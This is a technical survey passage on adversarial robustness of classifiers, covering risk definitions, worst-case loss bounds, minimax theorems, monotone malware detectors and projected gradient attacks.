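A rule that ignores its input can have a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true rule. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves this for conjunctions on uniformly random bits, with an attacker who can flip one bit. A true rule that is a conjunction of $k$ bits outputs 1 with probability $2^{-k}$, and is one flip away from outputting 1 with probability $k\,2^{-k}$. The attacker can change its output in either case, so its risk is the sum, $(k+1)/2^k$. A rule that always outputs 0 has a risk of only $2^{-k}$. For $k=3$ the risks are 0.5 and 0.125, so a learner that minimised this risk would reject the true rule.

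The corrupted-instance definition is useful because a trainer can evaluate it. Checking whether $f(z) \neq c(x)$ requires only the classifier and the label that came with $x$. The definition works even when labels are partly random and no function $c$ exists. Computing error-region risk requires the true label of every $z$, which ordinary datasets don't contain.

More data of the same kind may never supply the correct labels for perturbed inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input are equal and the label is defined as one of them, so no dataset of such inputs can show which one. An attacker who flips the first bit creates an input on which the two candidate rules disagree, and any prediction there is wrong under one of them. Whatever the learner outputs, its error-region risk is therefore at least 1/2 for one of the two rules. In such cases,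 the learner needs another source of labels, such as someone who labels inputs on request.

The prediction-change definition is convenient because it needs no labels, but it counts no errors for a classifier that always gives the same answer. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that such a classifier is completely consistent, although its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. The paper therefore considers only definitions that also require a correct answer at the original input.

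Gourdeau concludes that the choice of definition should depend on the problem. The corrupted-instance definition suits classes with a clear gap between them, such as the boats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It is less safe for handwritten digits, because some are a few strokes away from a different digit. The error-region definition is the right one for those, even if nobody can compute it from the dataset.

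### Why invariance cannot hold everywhere

Corrupted-instance and prediction-change risk reach zero only if predictions are constant on $U(x)$ around essentially every input that the data distribution produces. No useful classifier can meet the simpler requirement of constant predictions around every possible input. Suppose the input space is connected, meaning that it can't be split into two disjoint, non-empty open sets. (A set is open if each of its points has a ball around it that stays inside the set.) If every point $x$ has a ball of positive radius around it on which $f$ is constant, then $f$ is constant on the whole space.

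Let $y$ be any label that $f$ uses, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that receive it. Each point of $A$ has a ball around it whose points all receive the same label, so $A$ is open. The complement of $A$ is open for the same reason. Since the space is connected and $A$ is nonempty, the complement must be empty, so every input receives the label $y$.

For example, on the interval $[-1, 1]$ with radius 0.1, we can get from −1 to 1 in 20 steps of 0.1. Each step stays inside the ball around the previous point, so the label never changes, and −1 and 1 must have the same label. Smaller balls don't help, because the proof works for any positive radius. The same argument applies to inputs made of bits, since flipping one bit at a time links any two inputs.

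A trainer can therefore demand invariance only around inputs that are likely to occur, and must leave room between the classes for the prediction to change. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if the balls around the data form one connected region, the corrupted-instance risk can be zero only when the true label is constant. The gap between two classes has to be at least twice the attacker's radius. If no data fell between −0.1 and 0.1 in the earlier example, all three risks of the perfect classifier would be 0.

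### Classifiers that ignore real changes

When the perturbation set extends into another class, training on the old label teaches the classifier to ignore differences that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study inputs that exploit this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. An invariance-based adversarial example changes the true label but not the prediction, whereas the more familiar kind changes the prediction but not the true label. A constant classifier's prediction never changes, so every input from another class is an invariance-based example against it.

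Jacobsen and colleagues show that the two kinds of example can expose different faults in one classifier. Their inputs lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier estimates the radius but ignores 10 of the coordinates, and it gets nearly 100% of test inputs right. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until enough of its length lies in the ignored coordinates that the classifier misclassifies it as inner. The attacker can also push a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged. Corrupted-instance risk counts only the slide as an error, while error-region risk counts both.

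*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, the source of the earlier example of certified classifiers that labelled a 3 as an 8, tested MNIST classifiers for this fault. For each image, the attack rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match. It then moved the original image towards the match while staying within the budget. The attack did not use a classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

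Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of which were unmodified. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the automated attack changed the human label on 21% of images and the manual attack on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. An attack that limited the number of pixels changed, instead of the size of each change, succeeded on 55% of images and altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

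The researchers next checked whether classifiers agreed with the new human labels. The table compares this agreement with the usual robust accuracy, which is measured against the original labels. Binary-ABS is a defence that first reduces each pixel to black or white.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
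| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The agreement columns cover only images whose human label had changed. A budget of 0.4 is outside the adversarially trained model's claimed robustness, so that model's last two figures don't refute the defence. The other comparisons are fair, and the classifiers with the best robust accuracy did worst in them.

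One defence came with a proof that it kept the correct test label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples at that limit, but agreed with people on 63% of them. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

The 12% comes from images a researcher made with the aim of changing the digit, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier would fail in use. The budget of 0.4 is also very generous, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. But the researchers found that even models trained for budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than an undefended model, so choosing a smaller budget doesn't avoid the problem. Unlike robustness, excess invariance also extended beyond the training budget. A model trained at 0.2 had almost no robustness to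 ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was worse than the undefended model on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this because the dataset rarely contains the awkward cases. MNIST digits are centred and clean, so a classifier can rely on crude features that work there. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful after changes of up to 0.4, though it presumably has little to do with whether a person would see an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended model.

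*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* proves that building a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could classify any input correctly by comparing it with a single example of each class. A defender who wants truth proximity needs less, because the set $U(x)$ only has to stay within the right class and can leave out much of it.

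### Changing the target or the attacker

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, keep the perturbation set and change the answer that training demands inside it. They work with probabilities, so let $p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the true probabilities of the labels at $x$ and $q(\cdot \mid x)$ the model's. The usual robust error is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid z)\big)\Big],$$

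where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is 0 only if they match. This error pulls the model's answer at every $z$ towards the truth at $x$. The true probabilities generally don't minimise it, which Pang and colleagues consider an important reason why robust models lose accuracy. Their self-consistent robust error, SCORE, replaces $p(\cdot \mid x)$ with $p(\cdot \mid z)$. A model that matches the truth everywhere then has an error of 0.

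SCORE has the same practical difficulty as the error-region definition, since it requires the true probabilities at perturbed inputs. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the information that the optimiser would need, but the estimates were too noisy to use easily. They therefore replaced KL with a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality. Let $R$ be the usual robust error measured with $D$, let $R_{\text{SCORE}}$ be the self-consistent one, and let

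$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid z)\big)\Big],$$

which measures how much the truth itself varies within the perturbation set. Then

$$|R - C| \;\leq\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\leq\; R + C.$$

The upper bound holds because the distance from $p(\cdot \mid z)$ to $q(\cdot \mid z)$ is at most the distance from $p(\cdot \mid z)$ to $p(\cdot \mid x)$ plus the distance from $p(\cdot \mid x)$ to $q(\cdot \mid z)$. Lowering $R$ therefore lowers the upper bound on SCORE. But because of the lower bound, pushing $R$ far below $C$ must make SCORE worse. In a one-dimensional test where $C$ was about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, then rose once $R$ had dropped below $C$.

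These formulas apply to the earlier example on $[-1, 1]$. Its labels are certain, so we can set $D$ to 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. Then $R$ is the corrupted-instance risk, $R_{\text{SCORE}}$ is the error-region risk, and $C$ is 0.1. The classifier that always predicts +1 has $R = 0.5$, so its error-region risk must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and it is 0.55. The thresholds at 0 and 0.05 both have $R = 0.1$, so their error-region risks must lie between 0 and 0.2. Lowering $R$ therefore rules out bad classifiers but can't distinguish the true classifier from ones with nearby thresholds.

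Pang and colleagues replaced KL with a squared distance in existing training methods. With a million generated images as extra data, their models ranked at or near the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. But RobustBench scores each perturbed image against its original label. The ranking is good evidence that the squared distance trains well, but it can't show whether the models predict correctly when a perturbation changes the true label.

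The alternative is to judge the prediction against the original label and allow only perturbations that preserve the true label. Diochnos and colleagues mention a definition that requires the prediction to differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(z)$. With two labels, this amounts to the same restriction. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) uses a stricter restriction. It assumes that the true label depends on a score, and calls an attack consistent if it flips the model's prediction without changing the true score at all.

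For linear classifiers this gives a simple rule. Let the true score be $\langle w_\star, x \rangle$, a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, and let the model's score be $\langle \hat{w}, x \rangle$. A change $\delta$ preserves the true score only if it is perpendicular to $w_\star$. The attacker can therefore exploit only $\hat{w}_\perp$, the part of the model's weights that is perpendicular to the true weights. With an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, a consistent attack on $x$ exists if and only if

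$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat{w}_\perp\|_2 \;\geq\; |\langle \hat{w}, x \rangle|.$$

An unrestricted attacker can change the model's score by up to $\|\hat{w}\|_2$ per unit of budget. Suppose the true weights point along the first axis, the model has weights $(0.8, 0.6)$, which have length 1, and an input has a model score of 0.5. An unrestricted attacker needs a budget of 0.5 to bring that score to zero. A consistent attack can change only the second coordinate, so it needs $0.5/0.6$, or about 0.83. If the model's weights pointed in the same direction as the true weights, no budget would be enough for a consistent attack.

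Models trained on finite data rarely align perfectly with the true weights. Vilucchio and colleagues show that when those weights can vary continuously, even the best possible estimate from a finite amount of data per dimension is slightly misaligned. In their simplest setting, with a fixed budget and an imperfectly aligned random model, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Restricting the attacker to consistent attacks therefore doesn't eliminate the problem. The defender can gather more data to improve the alignment, or penalise large weights during training, which limits how much misalignment the attacker can use.

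Keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, so the resulting error is a lower bound on the error that label-preserving attacks can cause. The corrupted-instance risk is an upper bound. On $[-1, 1]$ with the threshold at 0.05, the true score is $x$ itself, so a consistent attacker can't move $x$ and the error stays at 0.025. An attacker who may move $x$ without changing its sign raises the error to 0.075, and an unrestricted attacker raises it to 0.1. For photographs, nobody has a formula for the true score, so a trainer can't impose the restriction directly and must instead choose $U(x)$ so that its members keep their label.

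## The worst-case loss and why no permitted attack can raise it

Once the defender has chosen a perturbation set and the answers to demand inside it, the training objective follows. The learner looks for the predictor $f$ that minimises

$$R_U(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{z \in U(x)} \ell(f(z), y)\Big].$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds, and it equals the maximum whenever the loss at some point of $U(x)$ reaches it. With the 0-1 error, $R_U(f)$ is the adversarial risk. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based their training method for neural networks on this objective. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular known attacks, so they wanted to state a guarantee first, then train towards it.

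### The bound

An attack is any rule $a$ that takes an example $(x, y)$ and returns a point $a(x, y)$ in $U(x)$. Since that point is one of those the supremum ranges over,

$$\ell\big(f(a(x,y)), y\big) \;\leq\; \sup_{z \in U(x)} \ell(f(z), y).$$

Averaging both sides over $\mathcal{D}$ preserves the inequality, so the expected loss under the attack is at most $R_U(f)$. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about $f$, acts at random, or coordinates attacks on many inputs, as long as each submitted input stays in its own set.

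The bound on the loss also limits the error rate. Since every wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, a worst-case logistic risk of 0.1 means that no permitted attack can cause errors on more than $0.1/0.69$, or about 14%, of examples.

The guarantee covers only one permitted edit to the original message. If a sender adds 20 words to a message and a colleague adds 20 more, the result is outside $U(x)$ and its loss may exceed the bound. For the same reason, the worst-case loss around an edited message $z$ can be higher than the worst-case loss around the original. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if $U(z) = U(x)$. This requires that the attacker can undo every edit and that two edits in a row never lead outside the set.

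Training against one fixed attack $a_0$ gives no such bound. It minimises the expected loss at $a_0(x, y)$, which is at most $R_U(f)$, so $R_U(f)$ can be high even when the training loss is low. Suppose the attacker can make either of two changes, and the defender trains only on inputs with the first. A predictor that is always right after the first change and always wrong after the second has a training error of 0 and an adversarial risk of 1. Adversarial training tries to avoid this by searching for a new attack each time the predictor changes.

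Minimising $R_U$ is harder than minimising ordinary risk because the best prediction at one input depends on the predictions nearby. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three classes on a line. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The class means are $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, and the classes make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. With $\mu = 1$, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error predicts the middle class between about −0.35 and 0.35. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5, it can push every input out of this band, which is only 0.69 wide. Keeping the band then gains nothing and brings the boundaries closer to the outer classes.

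| Classifier | Ordinary error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, best for ordinary error | 39.8% | 60.7% |
| Two outer labels, boundary at 0 | 41.1% | 51.6% |

The more robust classifier never predicts the middle class. Dobriban and colleagues also prove that for two normally distributed classes under $\ell_2$ attacks, one classifier minimises both kinds of risk if the classes are equal in size, but no classifier does if they are unequal.

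### The linear case

For a linear score, we can work out the supremum by hand. Take weights $w = (2, -1)$, an input $x = (1, 0.5)$ with label $y = +1$, and an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to 0.3. The margin is $y$ times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Before the attack, the margin is $2 \times 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

The first coordinate has a positive weight, so the attacker lowers it to 0.7. The second has a negative weight, so the attacker raises it to 0.8. The margin falls to $1.4 - 0.8 = 0.6$. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, rises from 0 to 0.4, and the logistic loss rises from 0.201 to 0.438. Since the margin stays positive, the prediction doesn't change.

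The general rule comes from splitting the margin after a change $\delta$ into two parts:

$$y\langle w, x + \delta\rangle = y\langle w, x\rangle + y\langle w, \delta\rangle.$$

The attacker controls only the second part. The dual norm of $w$ is defined as the largest value of $\langle w, u\rangle$ over all $u$ with $\|u\| \leq 1$, written $\|w\|_*$. Scaling $u$ by $\varepsilon$ and choosing its sign shows that the second part can fall to $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and no further. If the loss is a function $\phi$ of the margin that never increases as the margin grows, then

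$$\sup_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \phi\big(y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle\big) = \phi\big(y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, because the attacker can move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and so collects $\varepsilon|w_i|$ from each. The dual of the $\ell_1$ norm is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. With a budget of 0.3 in each norm, the example gives:

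| Attacker's norm | $\lVert w\rVert_*$ | Worst margin | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.438 |
| $\ell_2$ | 2.236 | 0.829 | 0.171 | 0.362 |
| $\ell_1$ | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.341 |

Training a linear model against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker therefore means minimising the average of $\log(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_1})$, which requires no search for attacks. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study this objective with an added penalty on $\|w\|_2^2$.

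The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ resembles the penalties on large weights often used in ordinary training. Dobriban and colleagues cite proofs that certain robust support vector machines are equivalent to regularised ones, and that robust regression is equivalent to the lasso, a method that penalises the $\ell_1$ norm. In the formula above, the penalty is inside the loss, so it matters little for examples that are far on the correct side. The attacker's norm determines which weights the penalty shrinks. For an $\ell_1$ attacker, the term penalises only the weight largest in magnitude. This would have suited Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, where a few very innocent words accounted for most of the attack's effect.

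### Committing before or after seeing the input

The objective $R_U$ lets the attacker see each input before choosing how to change it. Some attackers have to commit earlier. Someone who sticks a transparent film on a camera lens alters every picture in the same way, whatever the camera later sees. If one change $\delta$ must serve for all inputs, the attacker can achieve only the left-hand side of

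$$\max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta), y)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta}\, \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\big].$$

Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of its input, and the data consist of two equally likely points, 0.05 with label +1 and −0.05 with label −1. The attacker may shift inputs by up to 0.1 in either direction. A shift of −0.1 moves the first point to −0.05, where it is misclassified, and the second to −0.15, where it is still classified correctly. A shift of +0.1 does the reverse. No single shift causes both points to be misclassified, so the worst-case error is 1/2 if the attacker must apply the same shift to both, but 1 if the attacker can choose a separate shift for each.

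Training on the right-hand side covers both attackers. Donhauser and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that, in their setting, robustness to a separate change for each input implies robustness to a bounded shift in the mean of the distribution. The converse fails, as the two points show, so training against shared shifts gives no guarantee against an attacker who sees the inputs. But if the real attacker can only make shared changes, $R_U$ overstates the danger, and training on it may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

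Randomised predictors create a similar gap. Suppose the input is 0, its label is +1, and the attacker can again move it by up to 0.1. The defender has two classifiers. The first outputs +1 below 0.05 and −1 elsewhere, so it misclassifies the input if the attacker moves it to 0.1. The second outputs +1 above −0.05 and −1 elsewhere, so it misclassifies the input if the attacker moves it to −0.1. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker can choose the move that defeats it, and the error is 1. If the defender chooses between them with a fair coin toss for each input and the attacker can't see the result, either move succeeds half the time. If the attacker sees the result before moving, the error is 1 again.

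A defender who relies on the coin also has to limit how many times an attacker can try. If each submission gets a fresh toss, an attacker who submits the same altered input five times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - (1/2)^5$, about 97%.

### A game over distributions

We can also describe the attacker as someone who replaces the whole data distribution. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of inputs with each label. The attacker may replace them with $p_+'$ and $p_-'$, each within $\varepsilon$ of the original in the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance. In the informal definition that *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives, this means that moving each point by at most $\varepsilon$ can turn the old distribution into the new one. Formally,

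$$W_\infty(p, p') = \inf_{\gamma}\; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x, x') \sim \gamma} \|x - x'\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing points of $p$ with points of $p'$, and the essential supremum is the largest distance between paired points, ignoring pairs of total probability zero. Other Wasserstein distances limit an average distance instead, which would let the attacker move a few inputs very far. The $\infty$ version limits every input separately, as a norm ball does.

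Pydi and Jog, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that the two descriptions agree for binary classification with 0-1 error. For any region $A$ of inputs, the maximum probability that the attacker can move into $A$ equals the probability that an original input lies within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. Applying this to the region where the classifier is wrong for each label shows that adversarial risk equals the ordinary error rate on the worst permitted pair of distributions. They also address the problem that, for some decision regions, the expected worst-case error is undefined unless the sets that are assigned a probability are chosen carefully.

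This turns robust classification into a game in which the classifier wants a low error rate and the attacker a high one. Writing $\mathrm{err}(f, p')$ for the error rate of $f$ on the altered distributions, Pydi and Jog's minimax theorem states that

$$\inf_f\, \sup_{p'}\, \mathrm{err}(f, p') \;=\; \sup_{p'}\, \inf_f\, \mathrm{err}(f, p').$$

On the left, the defender chooses a classifier first and the attacker responds. On the right, the attacker chooses a pair of distributions first and the defender picks the best classifier for them. The left side is always at least as large as the right, and by the theorem they are equal, so neither player gains by moving second. Pydi and Jog also prove that a best classifier and a worst pair of distributions exist when inputs are lists of $d$ numbers.

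In the earlier example on $[-1, 1]$, the true label is the sign of $x$ and the attacker can move $x$ by 0.1. To create the worst pair, the attacker moves every positive input below 0.2 to the left by 0.1 and every negative input above −0.2 to the right by 0.1. Both groups then cover the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 evenly. These inputs make up 20% of the data, and any answer there is wrong half the time, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 0.1 on this pair. The classifier with its threshold at 0 has an error rate of at most 0.1 against any attack, so the value of the game is 0.1.

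Pydi and Jog give a formula for this value when both labels are equally common. Let $D_\varepsilon$ be the fraction of pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart when the two classes are paired to make that fraction as small as possible. The lowest possible adversarial risk is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_\varepsilon)$. In the example, 20% of each class can be paired within a distance of 0.2, so $D_\varepsilon = 0.8$ and the formula gives 0.1.

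*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) interprets the worst pair as an optimal attack. Even this attack fails as a fixed training target. For example, a classifier that predicts the true label outside the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and the opposite label inside it also has an error rate of 0.1 on the worst pair, because the two classes are equally common at every point of the overlap. But its adversarial risk is 0.2, since an attacker who adapts to it can fool it on every input between −0.2 and 0.2.

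The overlap also explains why every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 had the same adversarial risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* states that the best classifier is essentially unique only when, under some optimal attack, the inputs at which both classes are equally likely have total probability zero. Here those inputs have total probability 0.2. Uniqueness affects whether a surrogate loss can stand in for the 0-1 error.

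The theorem assumes that the defender may use any decision region. With only the two classifiers from the coin example, the defender's error is 1 when moving first and 0 when moving second. If both sides randomise, the expected error is 1/2 whoever moves first. A classifier that answers +1 everywhere within 0.1 of the input would have an error of 0 without randomising. Pydi and Jog contrast their result with earlier work by Pinot and colleagues, who used a different notion of perturbation and proved that no such equilibrium exists. Pydi and Jog's proof covers two labels and the 0-1 error, and they say it is unclear how to extend the equilibrium result further. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) credits them with the first minimax theorem of this kind and cites a similar one for surrogate losses.

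### From robust optimisation to neural networks

The objective is much older than adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues trace it to robust optimisation, the search for decisions that hold up under every value of some uncertain quantity. They trace that in turn to the statistician Abraham Wald, who treated statistical decisions as a game against nature.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game, but their filter predicted one strategy for the sender. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) instead used the maximum loss over all permitted attacks. The attacker can delete $K$ features from an input, as when a sensor fails or a sender drops an incriminating word. The worst case removes the $K$ largest positive terms $y\,w_i x_i$ from the margin. In the linear example those terms are 2 and −0.5, so deleting the first feature takes the margin from 1.5 to −0.5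 and changes the prediction. Globerson and Roweis showed that a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can find the classifier that best withstands such deletions. They applied it to spam filtering and handwritten digits.

*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Smola, 2007) then extended the idea to more general transformations of the input. It relies on the fact that the maximum of several convex functions is convex. If a linear model has a convex loss, its worst-case loss is therefore also convex in the weights, however irregular the perturbation set is. An optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, provided it can find the worst transformation at each step.

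Unlike a linear model, a neural network has a loss that isn't convex in the weights, and finding the worst $z$ is hard. Mądry and colleagues kept the objective and argued from experiments that a gradient-based search for $z$ works well enough in practice. Their guarantee depends on the quality of that search, whereas the linear model's follows from a formula.

### Invariance by construction

Another way to avoid the search is to choose a model whose loss no permitted attack can change. Suppose a function $c$ gives the same output for every input in $U(x)$, and the predictor uses only that output, so $f(z) = g(c(z))$. Then every input in $U(x)$ gets the same prediction, whatever $g$ is. The worst-case loss therefore equals the ordinary loss, and ordinary training of $g$ minimises both. The output $c(x)$ is called a canonical form of $x$. For example, a filter could handle a sender who swaps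 synonyms by replacing each word with the first word in its synonym group.

This works well only if the groups don't overlap. If the sender can change "cheap" to "low" and "low" to "sad", all three words must share one canonical form. With norm balls, the only canonical form is a constant, for the same reason that no useful classifier can be invariant around every input.

The method is better suited to some of the changes an attacker can make to malware. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, noticed that an attacker can easily switch a program between loading a library when it starts and loading it while it runs. They merged the two features into one that records only whether the program uses the library. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example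 of two interchangeable Windows functions for opening files. Replacing one with the other changes both counts but not their sum.

Other changes go in only one direction. An attacker can easily make a program read an extra file, but removing a file operation may break the malware. A monotone classifier exploits this. If $x \leq x'$ means that no feature of $x'$ is lower than the same feature of $x$, the classifier must satisfy

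$$x \leq x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \leq f(x'),$$

where 1 means malicious and 0 benign. As with the non-negative spam models described earlier, an attacker who can only raise features can't turn a 1 into a 0, however many they raise. For malware, the worst point in $U(x)$ is then $x$ itself, and harmless programs face no attack, so the worst-case error again equals the ordinary error on every example.

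To use the idea, Incer and colleagues had to decide which way an attacker could move each feature. They went through 13 categories of features and kept 8, at least in part. They dropped IP addresses and file metadata, which an attacker can change freely. They encoded digital signatures in reverse, with 1 meaning that a given trusted company has not signed the program, because an attacker can strip a signature but not forge one. They turned counts into yes-or-no features such as "opened at least 32 files". The guarantee depends on these judgements, and for several of them Incer and colleagues claim only that a change is "not trivial".

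They compared a monotone classifier on the remaining features with an ordinary one on all features, using 1.1 million programs collected between 2011 and 2014. With about 1% of harmless programs blocked, the ordinary classifier caught an average of 74.6% of malware over five test periods, and the monotone one caught 61.9%. Both the dropped features and the constraint contribute to the 13-point loss, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

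Incer and colleagues also tried a detector that blocks a program if either classifier flags it. It caught about 73% of malware at a similar rate of false alarms. Its monotone classifier caught 56%, and an attacker can't hide those programs by adding features, but could still disguise the other 17%. The combined detector recovers most of the lost accuracy on unaltered malware, but it guarantees catching less malware than the monotone classifier used alone, because the two classifiers have to share the permitted false alarms.

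Gimenez and colleagues tested monotone classifiers on features that an attacker can lower. They used EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs that includes the share of each byte value in a file. Adding text to a file lowers the share of every byte value that the text doesn't contain. All eight attacks failed on 73.5% of malware samples against monotone boosted trees, and on 75% against ordinary ones. With 40 features chosen to be hard to lower, no attack succeeded against the monotone trees, but the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of detection quality on which guessing scores 50%, fell from 92.7% to 76.2%.

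Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. If no permitted change turns a detector's verdict from 1 to 0, the verdict is itself a feature that the attacker can only raise, and a monotone classifier can repeat it. The theorem therefore shows that monotonicity doesn't rule out any robust detector, but doesn't help with finding good features.

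Recent work has reduced the drop in accuracy. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) convert each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers and keep the largest value at each position across all features. Adding features can't lower these maxima, and the final layer has non-negative weights, so adding features can't lower the score either. Only that layer's weights are constrained, so the earlier part of the network can be as complex as the designer likes. Herzog et al. trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1 scores on apps that no attacker had altered. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

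| Type of detector | Unconstrained F1 | Monotone F1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network on a fixed feature list | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Herzog and colleagues' network | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The strongest attack added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. It disguised at least 96% of the malware that the unconstrained detectors had caught, but none of the malware that the monotone detectors had caught. Monthly retraining on attacked samples brought the unconstrained version of Herzog and colleagues' network back to an F1 of 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker also adapted to avoid being selected for human review.

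Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable for a monotone detector. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, the detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one too. According to Herzog and colleagues, this affects 32% of malware when the detector sees a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when it sees every feature. Attackers can also look for ways to remove malicious features without breaking the program, a problem Herzog and colleagues leave open.

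## Computing the worst case: attacks give lower bounds, certificates give upper bounds

A formula gives the worst point in $U(x)$ for linear and monotone models, but rarely for deep networks. Many deep networks consist of layers of ReLU units, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, so each unit either outputs zero (off) or passes its input on unchanged (on). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear function and its worst point would be easy to find. But a perturbation can switch units on and off, and 100 units that could each be on or off have about $10^{30}$ combinations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a proof that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so we don't expect an algorithm that is fast on every network.

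Trainers settle for bounds instead. A search for attacks returns a loss that some permitted input really causes, so the true maximum is at least that high. Other methods calculate a number that no permitted input can exceed, without finding the worst input. Together they give

$$\underline{L}(x,y) \;\leq\; \max_{z \in U(x)} \ell(f(z), y) \;\leq\; \overline{L}(x,y).$$

Adversarial training minimises the lower bound $\underline{L}$, and certified training minimises the upper bound $\overline{L}$. A low $\overline{L}$ proves that the worst-case loss is low, but $\underline{L}$ can be low just because the attack failed to find the worst case.

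### Projected gradient ascent

The standard search, which Mądry and colleagues used, climbs the loss surface from a starting point in $U(x)$. Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it goes uphill. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball it works as follows:

1. Pick a random point $z_0$ in $U(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every entry by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
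3. If the result is outside $U(x)$, project it back.
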